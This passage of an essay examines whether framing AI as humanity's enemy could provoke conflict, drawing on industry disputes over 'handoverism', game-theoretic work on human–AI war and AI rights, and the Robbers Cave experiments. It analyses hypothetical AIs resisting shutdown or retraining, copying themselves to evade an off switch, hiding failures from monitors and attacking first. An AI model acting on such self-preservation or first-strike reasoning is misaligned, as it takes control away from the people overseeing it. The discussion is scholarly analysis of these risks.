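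In the autumn of 2026, leaders of the AI companies began to divide in a similar way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared himself "unapologetically on Team Humanity" (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, lectured at Harvard on what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people in the industry agree this is inevitable, not that it is good. OpenAI published the lecture in November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own. In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), an unnamed employee of a large AI company calls rule by a benevolent AI "not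 my preferred outcome", but sees no other option and considers it much better than everyone dying. Critics called the willingness to accept such an outcome "handoverism".

On 25 November the news site Axios linked this position to Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said people at Anthropic commonly believed humans should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills quoted an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also reported his view that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over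 the future. Neither had named Anthropic. The company replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but distinguished it from letting AI do a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on such tasks was mixed, and he thought society might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’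 free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, thought that the divide between the two sides might be narrower in practice than in rhetoric, and reported that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Five days after the Axios report, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

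Outside the companies, people disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the Axios framing uncharitable and Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. He also thought no company had a good plan for building superintelligence without handing over control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders pointed towards support for a handover. Williams also associated the idea with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

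This dispute fits the objection fairly well. Altman's phrase "Team Humanity" implies another team, and by the end of November the people suspected of being on it were a rival company's staff and members of a social movement. But the companies had other reasons to quarrel. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, as Mills noted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), and Amodei accused his rivals of commercial positioning. There was also a real question about how much authority to give machines, and if some employees do favour handing it over, the public has an interest in knowing.

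People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to talk of enemies. Critics of such language argue that two groups who each expect the other to destroy them are more likely to fight and less likely to look for a deal that suits both. Telling a large audience that two leaders hate each other may strengthen that expectation, even if they do. Others reply that hostility can be one-sided. If one group is already endangering another, the victims may be worse off for not knowing it, and people who think a company is gambling with everyone's lives can hardly be expected to keep quiet. But they can demand that the company stop without calling its staff murderers. Engineers might change their minds about a project if they hear it is too dangerous, but they will probably stop listening if they are called murderers.

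### AI as a hazard

The hazard frame would avoid some of these quarrels, because nobody can side with a danger that has no intentions. Yang compares AI to a pathogen because of how it spreads. Developers in poorer countries already send about two-thirds of their traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace to Chinese models, and some American companies use these models too. A serious failure could therefore begin almost anywhere, and an engineer would probably notice it before a government minister did. An early-warning system could alert others without anyone first having to agree on who the enemy was. Companies and governments might also report accidents more readily if doing so did not make them look like accomplices.

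Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise think that risk language suits international agreements better than threat language does, because it lets people treat the danger as serious without declaring a permanent emergency. Their example is a series of statements in which scientists who met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice warned of catastrophic risks to humanity and asked for international governance, but did not call for exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that risk language has a drawback too, because it can make people feel insecure all the time.

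People can also describe AI as a hazard without settling whether machines want anything. Mitchell, who doubts that they do, told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role. The people at risk would need the same protection whether or not the system wanted anything.

However, a natural pathogen has no manufacturer, so Yang's comparison can obscure the companies' role as easily as calling AI an enemy does. Honigsbaum suggests a better comparison, to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. If such a pathogen escaped, people would ask which laboratory made it and who paid for the work.

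The hazard frame may also motivate people less. According to securitisation theory, people are more loyal to their nations than to humanity, perhaps because a nation faces a clearly defined "other". A hostile AI could give humanity an "other" too, but a hazard such as a reactor accident could not. Studies of metaphor give only mixed support to the idea that an enemy motivates people more. Climate change and the pandemic provide a larger test, since both are shared hazards that politicians have often described in the language of war.

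The most serious weakness is that AI might act strategically. A virus can evolve to resist a drug, but an AI agent might be able to read the plan for containing it. If Hinton is right about subgoals, the agent could also have reason to hide failures from the people monitoring it. An early-warning system that relied on the agent's own reports, or on tests the agent could recognise, might then miss the most dangerous cases. Engineers can prepare for this by assuming that a system will try to get around their controls, as they already do with human hackers. They can do this without knowing whether the system is hostile to people, and without asking the public to treat it as an enemy.

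## The view that hostility towards AI could produce hostile AI

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, a rumour ruins a sound bank. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail and withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to withdraw theirs, until the bank fails. Another of his examples was war. If two countries both think that war between them is inevitable, each will respond to the other's moves with "defensive" preparations, which makes war more likely.

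A self-fulfilling prophecy has to be false at the start. If a bank is already insolvent, a rumour that it is insolvent is an accurate warning. Similarly, if advanced AI systems would turn on people however people treated them, warnings about hostile AI would be correct. Anyone who thinks that hostility towards AI could make AI hostile must assume that at least some systems would otherwise leave people alone.

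Hostility towards AI could produce hostile AI through incentives or through learning. An AI system that expects people to attack it has a reason to act against them first, even if it has nothing against them. A language model might also learn the role of humanity's enemy from text that casts AI in that role, without reasoning about its incentives. Researchers can study learning by training models on different texts. The argument about incentives applies to AI systems that can plan against people, and so far rests mainly on theories of war between states.

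### Shooting first in self-defence

When Reagan proposed missile defences, Gorbachev threatened to build more offensive weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this kind of security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Both conditions could hold between people and AI. Suppose a company gives an AI agent an off switch as a precaution. The agent is in the middle of a long task that it couldn't finish if it were switched off, so it copies itself to another server, also as a precaution. The company finds the copy and takes it for an attempted escape. It tightens its controls and warns other companies, which gives the next agent more reason to prepare. Neither side wanted a fight, but each precaution could also be used against the other side. The agent could use its copy as a base for an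 attack, and the company could use the off switch to replace the agent even when there is no emergency.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on nuclear strategy, described a faster version of the problem in 1960. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. However, the burglar might shoot first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot, and realising this gives the householder a reason to shoot first. The burglar can work that out too, so each man's fear increases the other's, and whoever fires can sincerely call it self-defence.

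Schelling's problem depends on the advantage of shooting first. During the Cold War, both superpowers put nuclear missiles on submarines, which a surprise attack was unlikely to destroy. A government that could still retaliate after an attack had less need to fire at the first alarm. An AI system that people could delete in a moment would have no chance to retaliate, and people might have none against an AI that could disable their power grids and communications at once.

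An AI with no ill will towards people could be in the burglar's position if it believed that people would destroy it if they discovered it had goals of its own. Public talk of AI as the enemy of all humans would be some evidence for that belief.

### Why a deal might fail

War destroys resources, so two frightened opponents still have a reason to make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from this point and asks what could prevent a deal between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. If the two sides have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the world's resources, each can expect half of the remaining 80 percent, or 40 percent. An equal split without a war gives each of them 50 percent, so both should prefer it.

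The calculation changes if they disagree about who would win. If each side puts its own chances at 70 percent, each expects to get 56 percent of the resources by fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to how a system would perform in a conflict, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. People who assume that AIs will always be "docile slaves" might see no need to bargain at all.

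Changes in power cause a different problem. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning today, but people expect the AIs to have a 90 percent chance next year. The AIs can promise to respect an equal split, but next year they will be strong enough to demand new terms, and people could then expect only 8 percent from fighting. People may therefore prefer to fight now. The AIs can foresee this and may strike first. Goldstein's precedent for such reasoning is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a nuclear power.

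The same problem makes it hard to compromise on an off switch, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and people who give up the switch lose power too. AI developers also expect their systems to keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI may speed up that improvement.

If humans and AIs went to war, they might struggle to limit it. In the Korean War, by contrast, China and the United States kept their fighting to Korea. Countries at war may also spare each other's civilians because each has its own to protect. But AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica.

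None of these three problems requires hatred. Goldstein mentions hostility only in a short list of further causes. Ethnic conflicts tend to turn violent when one group feels that another threatens its existence, and political leaders might blame AI for lost jobs and start a war on it as a distraction. These remarks are the closest part of the paper to the common adversary frame, and also the most speculative, because they extend findings about human groups to machines.

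### The game between humans and AIs

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib also argue, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), that current law makes conflict likely. They note that an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If 40 percent of its goals overlap with the company's, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. This requires no animosity, since software companies retire old versions of their products all the time. But the old system cannot achieve its goals after the company has deleted or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist. Police, courts and perhaps armies would take the company's side, so the AI might see all of them as opponents, even though the dispute began with one firm.

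Salib and Goldstein also cite experiments in which models tried to avoid replacement. These resemble the ones Hinton has described, and are open to Quanta Magazine's objection that researchers had told a model to achieve its goal at all costs.

The paper simplifies the situation to a game with two players, "AIs" and "humans", who can each attack or ignore the other. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by AIs is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker will try to disable its opponent permanently, because a half-measure would invite retaliation. In their payoff table, each cell lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

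| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AIs therefore do better by attacking in both cases. The same is true of the humans, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two states when we leave out the shared danger.

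Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. That order assumes that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war between two attackers does the most damage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

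This game is a poor fit for the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. An AI in this position would attack even if it were certain that people meant well, because it would gain 2,000 by doing so. Neither friendly nor hostile talk would change its choice. In Merton's bank, by contrast, depositors who expect others to leave their money in are happy to do the same. Hostile expectations can cause a conflict only in an assurance game, where each side would rather keep the peace with a peaceful opponent.

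Threats of legal penalties do not deter an AI that already expects people to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose. Basic decency towards AIs may not be enough either, though it could prevent war in some cases. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that protects AIs from deletion but lets companies make them work. If the law raised an obedient AI's payoff from nothing to 1,500, while humans got 3,500, the AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and there would be no war.

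However, this peace is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work. The AIs would obey only if they got more than 1,000, which would leave the humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. But if the humans ignored them, the AIs would attack. The AIs might also doubt that people would keep a promise that costs them money.

### How trade could make peace pay

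Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and pursue their own interests. The most obvious contract, a promise not to attack each other, would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They have smaller deals in mind, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes.

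Without a contract, both sides would be tempted to cheat. The buyer would gain most by taking the vaccine without paying, and the AI by taking the payment without delivering. A court that makes cheats pay damages removes the temptation. If each honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, one exchange earns far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack can happen only once, whereas trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001.

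The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game. Each side would rather trade if the other will trade too, but would still rather attack than wait to be attacked. Hostile expectations could do harm here, and how much depends on the gains from trade. If an AI expects 1,667 exchanges, it should choose trade over an immediate attack only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that people will trade too. If it expects 2,000 exchanges, worth 6,000 in total, it only has to think that people are more likely than not to trade. If it expects 5,000, even a 10 percent chance that they will trade is enough. An AI with a great deal to gain from people could therefore encounter a lot of hostile rhetoric without having a reason to attack.

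The AI must also care about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their calculation and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth even 0.1 percent less to the AI than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, so trade is never worth as much as a successful attack. The result is the same if the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its owner will replace it after each exchange. Companies that often replace their models may therefore weaken the case for peace, even if they mean no harm.

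Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from people, who have similar needs and abilities, so it may not carry over to AI.

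### Fear without hatred

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is prejudice against beings who are different, and says that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, agrees that people have often mistaken harmless strangers for murderers, but replies that "not all fear is hatred", and that it is reasonable to keep someone away from your children if that person really does want to kill them. Hanson expects AIs to have fairly human values because companies will design them for human jobs, and expects laws to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith doubts that laws made to protect humans would still hold if AIs had most of the power.

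*Being nicer than Clippy* is part of Carlsmith's series about how beings with different values should treat each other. It discusses the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith then imagines humans who are kind and obey the law, but spend all their spare money on paperclips and stack them in their back gardens. Liberal societies would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors. An AI that kills people or steals their property is an aggressor, and people may defend themselves against it, but it is less clear that strange values alone justify treating an AI as an enemy.

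Carlsmith therefore wants humans to be beings that aliens could create without having to fear us. That means not killing or enslaving those with different values, and helping them when that requires little sacrifice. This is mainly a moral argument, so it could be right even if AIs never returned the kindness. In a summary of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith adds that such norms may have practical benefits in conflicts between humans and AIs. Carlsmith also warns that philosophical discussion can distract people from the technical work needed to stop AIs from killing everyone.

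Carlsmith also warns about kindness in the first essay in the series. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. He filmed them, petted them and declared his love for them, and refused to put electric fences around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but wrong if he assumed they saw him the same way. An AI may be harder to read than a bear, because companies train it to seem human and it may have reasons to appear friendlier than it is.

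### Whether AIs would return the favour

Treadwell's death shows why being pleasant to AI is not enough. A system that does not care about people will not spare them because they speak well of it. But the argument for trade does not require AIs to like people, just as bakers need no special affection for their customers to sell them bread. An indifferent AI could keep the peace because doing so gets it more of what it wants, as long as people have something to offer.

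People might have something to offer AI even if it became better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein compare such an AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of work by doing it herself, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and spend its computing power on something more valuable. But this only works if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, and an AI that was short of energy might prefer to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

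An AI that could defeat humanity quickly, with little risk and without damaging anything it wanted, would have no reason to settle for a long series of small gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference in this case: "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, and suggest that people could delay it by preparing to make a war more damaging to the AI. For example, people could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. This may be sensible, but the peace they propose would then depend partly on a threat.

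People could control AI without hostility and still come into conflict with it. Many who want strong controls would say that they feel no hostility towards AI, just as banks audit employees they believe are honest. On this view, people can keep off switches and monitor AI systems without calling them enemies, and so avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy without giving up any safety. But Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining an AI as an attack, and a system trying to finish its work has the same reason to resist shutdown however politely people do it. People could still make this conflict less severe by changing what happens to an AI that cooperates. An AI that can expect some protection from deletion, or some resources of its own, has less reason to risk a fight.

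AIs might exploit such generosity. An AI that can own property might use its wealth to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power until it no longer needs people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to AI rights. AIs would have to report how they used computing power, could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would face harsh penalties for small violations. They would also have no right to privacy or to make unlimited copies of themselves.

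Even so, Salib and Goldstein believe that giving AI rights is more likely to prevent a conflict than to worsen one, because without rights a moderately powerful AI would almost certainly attack. That conclusion depends heavily on the prisoner's dilemma they started with. If developers could keep such an AI under control for decades, or give it goals close enough to their own, conflict would be much less certain and the danger of making the AI richer would matter more.

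Both the game and the common adversary frame treat AIs as a single side. A reader who replied to Carlsmith doubted that they would form one. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as a group. AIs may be divided in the same way, and one that tried to organise a revolt would risk exposure each time it approached another. If so, treating all AIs as the enemy might be a mistake, because it could give them a common interest that they would otherwise lack, much as Reagan thought an alien invasion would make Americans and Russians forget their differences. Goldstein suggests making cooperation among AIs harder by building them in many different ways and giving them ties to particular countries.

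### What each side has to assume

The disagreement over this view is largely about what kind of AI people will face, since hostility could provoke conflict with some systems but would hardly matter with others.

| | Hostility could provoke a conflict if the AI... | Hostility would matter little if the AI... |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | wants things that people can provide or leave it free to pursue | wants what its developers intended, or wants resources that people need to survive |
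| **Power** | could do great harm but might lose a war | is too weak to resist, or strong enough to win cheaply |
| **Foresight** | predicts how people will treat it and values future gains | does not plan that far ahead, or would attack whatever it expected |

The AI would also have to take hostile talk as a sign of what people will do. Salib and Goldstein point out that promises of friendship are weak evidence, since someone planning an attack could make them too. They recommend granting AIs rights early, while they are still weak, because giving up the chance to exploit them would be a more convincing sign of good intentions. Hostile words can be weak evidence as well, since a politician who calls AI an enemy may also open a data centre. A capable AI would probably learn more from how often companies delete their models, and from what the law allows companies to do, than from a newspaper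 column.

The common adversary frame may matter most through its influence on how laws and governments treat AI. Voters who think of AI as humanity's enemy are unlikely to let it own property or sue its maker. A government that believes war with AI is inevitable, and that AI grows stronger every year, may decide to attack while it still can. An AI that foresaw this decision would have a reason to attack first.

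## What experiments show about groups with a common enemy

In the summer of 1949 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif took twenty-four boys to an isolated camp in Connecticut and set them against each other, hoping the camp could serve as a small model of relations between nations. He and his colleagues ran two more camps, in 1953 and 1954, but they tried uniting the boys against a common enemy only in 1949. At the last camp, in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, they rejected that idea and gave the boys shared problems to solve instead. Robbers Cave became one of the best-known experiments in social psychology, and people often cite it mistakenly as proof that a common enemy turns rivals into friends.

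### An outside softball team

The researchers wanted boys as alike as possible, so that nobody could blame a quarrel on religion, class or upbringing. Most were 11 or 12, and all were white, Protestant, healthy and from settled middle-class homes. Their parents knew the camps were for research but not that the staff planned to start a conflict, and the boys knew neither. Sherif posed as the caretaker, "Mr. Mussey", partly to explain his Turkish accent, as Bazar recounts in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, a history based on Sherif's papers.

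An early report by Sherif, in *Light From Psychology on Intercultural Relations*, describes how the 1949 camp began. For three days all the boys slept in one bunkhouse and chose their own friends. The staff then split them into two groups of twelve and deliberately separated friends, so that if four boys had spent their time together, two went to each group. Hikes and other activities that needed everyone's help soon produced new friendships, mostly within the new groups. Competitive games followed, along with situations in which one group frustrated the other. One boy objected, "let anything happen to him!", when his own counsellor advised a hot, tired boy from the other group not to drink.

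To calm the boys down, the researchers had the two groups join forces against a softball team from outside the camp. Sherif later wrote in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that this "yielded effective results", but he gave no figures. Bazar, however, writes that the peace was only temporary and that the boys now had a new conflict with a third group.

Sherif thought that giving groups a common enemy worked, but he did not recommend it. Uniting some groups against others, he wrote, "means larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". He had used the method in 1949 as an expedient, to reduce the hostility left by the experiment. The same objection applies to Friedman's favourite precedent, the understanding between Nixon and Mao, because it brought two countries together against a third.

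### The joint tasks at Robbers Cave

In 1954 the staff formed the two groups in advance, and neither knew at first that the other existed. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The staff then announced a tournament with pocket knives for the winners. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers stole a pair of jeans from the Eagles' leader, painted "The Last of the Eagles" on them in orange and carried them as a flag.

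The researchers first tested whether the boys would make peace if they simply spent time together. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) lists seven such occasions over two days, including meals, films and firecrackers on the Fourth of July. The two groups sat apart, shouted insults and threw mashed potatoes at each other. Some of the Rattlers refused to write with their pencils because the brand was Eagle.

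The researchers then introduced superordinate goals, the first of which was to restore the camp's water supply. Staff closed the valve on the camp's tank, rolled two boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They told the boys that about 25 people were needed to find the fault. Search parties from both groups followed the pipe and were thirsty when they met at the tank. They spent more than 45 minutes trying to clear the tap, taking turns and borrowing each other's knives, while boys who had lost interest caught lizards together. When the water came, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had no canteens. The two groups were throwing food again that evening.

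The next task was to pay for a film, *Treasure Island*, which supposedly cost more than the camp could afford. The boys voted for each group to pay $3.50. This cost each of the nine Eagles 39 cents and each of the eleven Rattlers 31 cents, but the boys treated it as fair because the groups paid the same.

By now the staff were running out of believable emergencies to stage, so they drove everyone to a lake 60 miles away. There, the driver pretended that the truck that was to fetch lunch would not start. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to the bumper and pulled, at first with the Eagles on one end and the Rattlers on the other, and then all mixed together. "We won the tug-of-war against the truck!" one of them shouted. The Eagles' leaders had just decided to cook separately, but lunch included an eight-pound can of uncut meat, and both groups began preparing it together while still arguing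 about it. The staff had also mixed up the tent poles and pegs so that neither group could pitch its tent without trading parts.

On the last night, the groups took turns entertaining each other around a campfire without prompting from the staff. Most of the boys chose to go home on the same bus. When it stopped for refreshments, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone, although they knew it would have paid for everything they wanted for themselves.

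After the tournament and again at the end of camp, the researchers asked each boy about his friends and dislikes and had him rate both groups on qualities such as "brave" and "sneaky".

| Percentage of each group's answers | Rattlers after the rivalry | Rattlers after the joint tasks | Eagles after the rivalry | Eagles after the joint tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4 | 36.4 | 7.5 | 23.2 |
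| Dislikes that went to the other group | 75 | 15 | 95 | 47.1 |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53 | 4.5 | 76.9 | 22.6 |
| Favourable ratings of the other group | 34.9 | 86.3 | 15.4 | 68 |

These are large changes, but most friendships were still within the groups, and nearly half of the Eagles' dislikes were still for Rattlers. The experiment also had only one pair of groups and no comparison camp where boys spent the same amount of time without joint tasks, so some of the hostility might have faded anyway once the tournament was over.

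The Robbers Cave experiment contained some hints of a common enemy. When the water ran low, staff mentioned that vandals had tampered with the system in the past, so that the boys would not blame the staff. At the lake, the Rattlers saw a poisonous snake in the water and warned the Eagles, and all the boys stood on the pier for about 15 minutes discussing what Sherif and colleagues call "this common threat coming from nature". They then went swimming together somewhere else. The boys also treated a truck as an opponent. The researchers did not measure the effect of these common threats separately, so the incidents do not test it. Comparing the 1949 and 1954 camps also cannot show that shared goals work better than common enemies, because the boys in 1949 apparently faced only one outside team, while the joint tasks in 1954 went on for several days.

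### What the staff did

Critics have questioned how much of the conflict came from the boys themselves. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) draws on the archives and on interviews with former campers and staff. The researchers had orders to keep their distance, but they supplied the matches for burning flags, were present when the boys planned raids and let them fight with food until the cooks threatened to resign. O. J. Harvey, who organised the 1954 camp, had looked for athletic boys because they seemed more likely to compete fiercely. Harvey also told Perry that the staff let the Eagles win the tournament because some of the Eagles were homesick and might have left if they lost. According to a Kirkus Reviews review of Perry's book *The Lost Boys*, one of the researchers admitted to Perry that the staff had "engineered events and set up misinformation" to make one group retaliate against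 the other.

The 1953 camp, in New York State, is more awkward for Sherif. As in 1949, the boys had time to make friends before the staff divided them, but this time they would not turn on each other. When one team congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, a counsellor called the winners "soft". With time running out, staff pulled down a tent, hoping its owners would blame the other group. Then a boy found a notebook full of observations, which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment, and Sherif ended it early. He first acknowledged that the boys had found out, but in later accounts he wrote vaguely of "unfavorable conditions". Bazar credits the psychologist Frances Cherry with rediscovering this change in 1995.

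Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, defend Sherif by treating this failure as a finding. They argue that the boys in 1953 had already formed friendships and a shared sense of "us", which kept the competition friendly. They also cite an independent replication from 1983 in which boys with a similar bond competed without much hostility. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the 1949 study, in which the boys also spent their first days together and then became enemies as planned. Perry reports that both teams in 1953 accused the staff of bias. The adults running the camp may have become the boys' common adversary, though the study was not designed to test that.

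Perry's evidence also has limits, as Perry (2018) explains in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*. The names in the observers' notes are blacked out, the men's memories were often hazy after sixty years, and the book reconstructs some of the dialogue. Even so, the men's memories mostly agreed with the official record.

The criticism weakens Sherif's account of how conflict begins more than his account of how it ends. If adults had to provoke the boys, rivalry over prizes may not be enough to make groups hate each other. But by the end of the tournament the Rattlers and Eagles disliked each other, whatever the cause, and they disliked each other much less after the joint tasks. However, the staff had also staged those tasks to make peace between the groups, without the boys knowing, and they controlled the camp's food, water and transport.

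### From "us and them" to "we"

Working together could have changed the boys' feelings because they enjoyed succeeding, or because they got to know each other as individuals. Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and their colleagues proposed that cooperation works largely by creating a common ingroup identity, and they tested this idea in the laboratory.

*Reducing Intergroup Bias* (1989) describes an experiment with pairs of three-person groups. Each group discussed how to survive a plane crash in winter, and then the two groups met. The experimenters encouraged some participants to see all six people as one group, for instance by seating members of the two groups alternately around a table and having them choose a single name. They encouraged others to keep thinking of two groups, or to think of six separate individuals. Participants in the one-group and individual conditions favoured their original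 group less than those in the two-group condition. Those who thought of one group came to like the former outsiders more, whereas those who thought of individuals came to like their former partners less.

A second experiment, *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (1990), varied cooperation and seating separately. Two groups that kept their separate identities became less biased when they worked together. A statistical analysis linked this to members' growing sense of being one group. Seating people as one group also reduced bias, even without cooperation. Neither study gave the participants an enemy. Sitting together, sharing a name or working on a shared task was enough to make people feel part of one larger group, at least among strangers whose original groups were less than an hour or so old.

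A field study by Jason Nier and colleagues, *Changing Interracial Evaluations and Behavior* (2001), came closer to real divisions. Black and white interviewers approached white fans before a university football game, wearing either the home team's hat or its opponent's. Nearly 60 percent of fans agreed to answer a black interviewer's questions if the hat was their own team's, compared with fewer than 40 percent if it was the other team's. The hat made little difference for white interviewers. Here the shared identity did have a rival, the opposing team. The study does not show whether a hat would have worked as well on a day without a game.

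### Games with a rival group

Economists and psychologists have tested the effect of a rival more directly with public-goods games, in which each player can keep some money or give it up to benefit the group. Suppose that contributing costs a player 5 and gives each of the group's three members, including the contributor, 3. Contributing leaves a player 2 worse off than keeping the money, so a selfish player keeps it. But if all three contribute, each gets 9 for a cost of 5 and is 4 better off than if nobody had contributed.

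The game changes if there is a second group of three and each contribution also takes 3 from every member of the other group. A contributor still loses 2 on their own contribution. But if all six players contribute, each gains 9 from their own group's contributions, loses 9 to the other group's, and ends up poorer by the 5 they put in. Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef compared these two kinds of game in 1994. Players contributed almost twice as often when there was a rival group, even though their private incentive was the same and contributing now helped make everyone poorer.

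*Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, a 2010 paper by Klaus Abbink and colleagues, measured how much groups lost by spending money to compete for a prize. By the end, their losses were 257 percent of what theory predicted for selfish players. The losses rose to 869 percent of the prediction when members could fine teammates who contributed too little, although such fines make people better off in ordinary public-goods games.

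These results support the old belief that an enemy unites a group. But each group in these experiments was one side of a contest, and its enemy was the other side. The results are therefore better evidence of what the rival-state frame does within America or within China than of what a common adversary would do between them. They may encourage a government that wants its citizens to pay for an AI race.

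It is also doubtful that people contribute in order to hurt the other side. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv gave players the added option of helping their own group without harming the rivals, and most of those who contributed took it. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 212 results by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu, found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with others by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). With a difference of that size, someone dealing with a fellow member would be more cooperative than someone dealing with an outsider in roughly 59 out of 100 random pairs. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu attribute this modest effect more to favouring insiders than to disliking outsiders.

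A worse threat can also reduce cooperation, as *By-Product Mutualism and the Ambiguous Effects of Harsher Environments* (Kris De Jaegher and Britta Hoyer, 2016) shows mathematically. Suppose two farmers each own half of a river bank, and a high flood is expected. If one has built a wall along his half, the other has a strong reason to complete it. If neither has built anything, a farmer who walls only his own half would be wasting his money, and a higher flood makes that waste more certain. Greater danger therefore gives each farmer more reason to do what he expects the other to do. Similarly, two states in the AI race would restrain themselves only if each trusted the other to do so.

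### Leaders who need a threat

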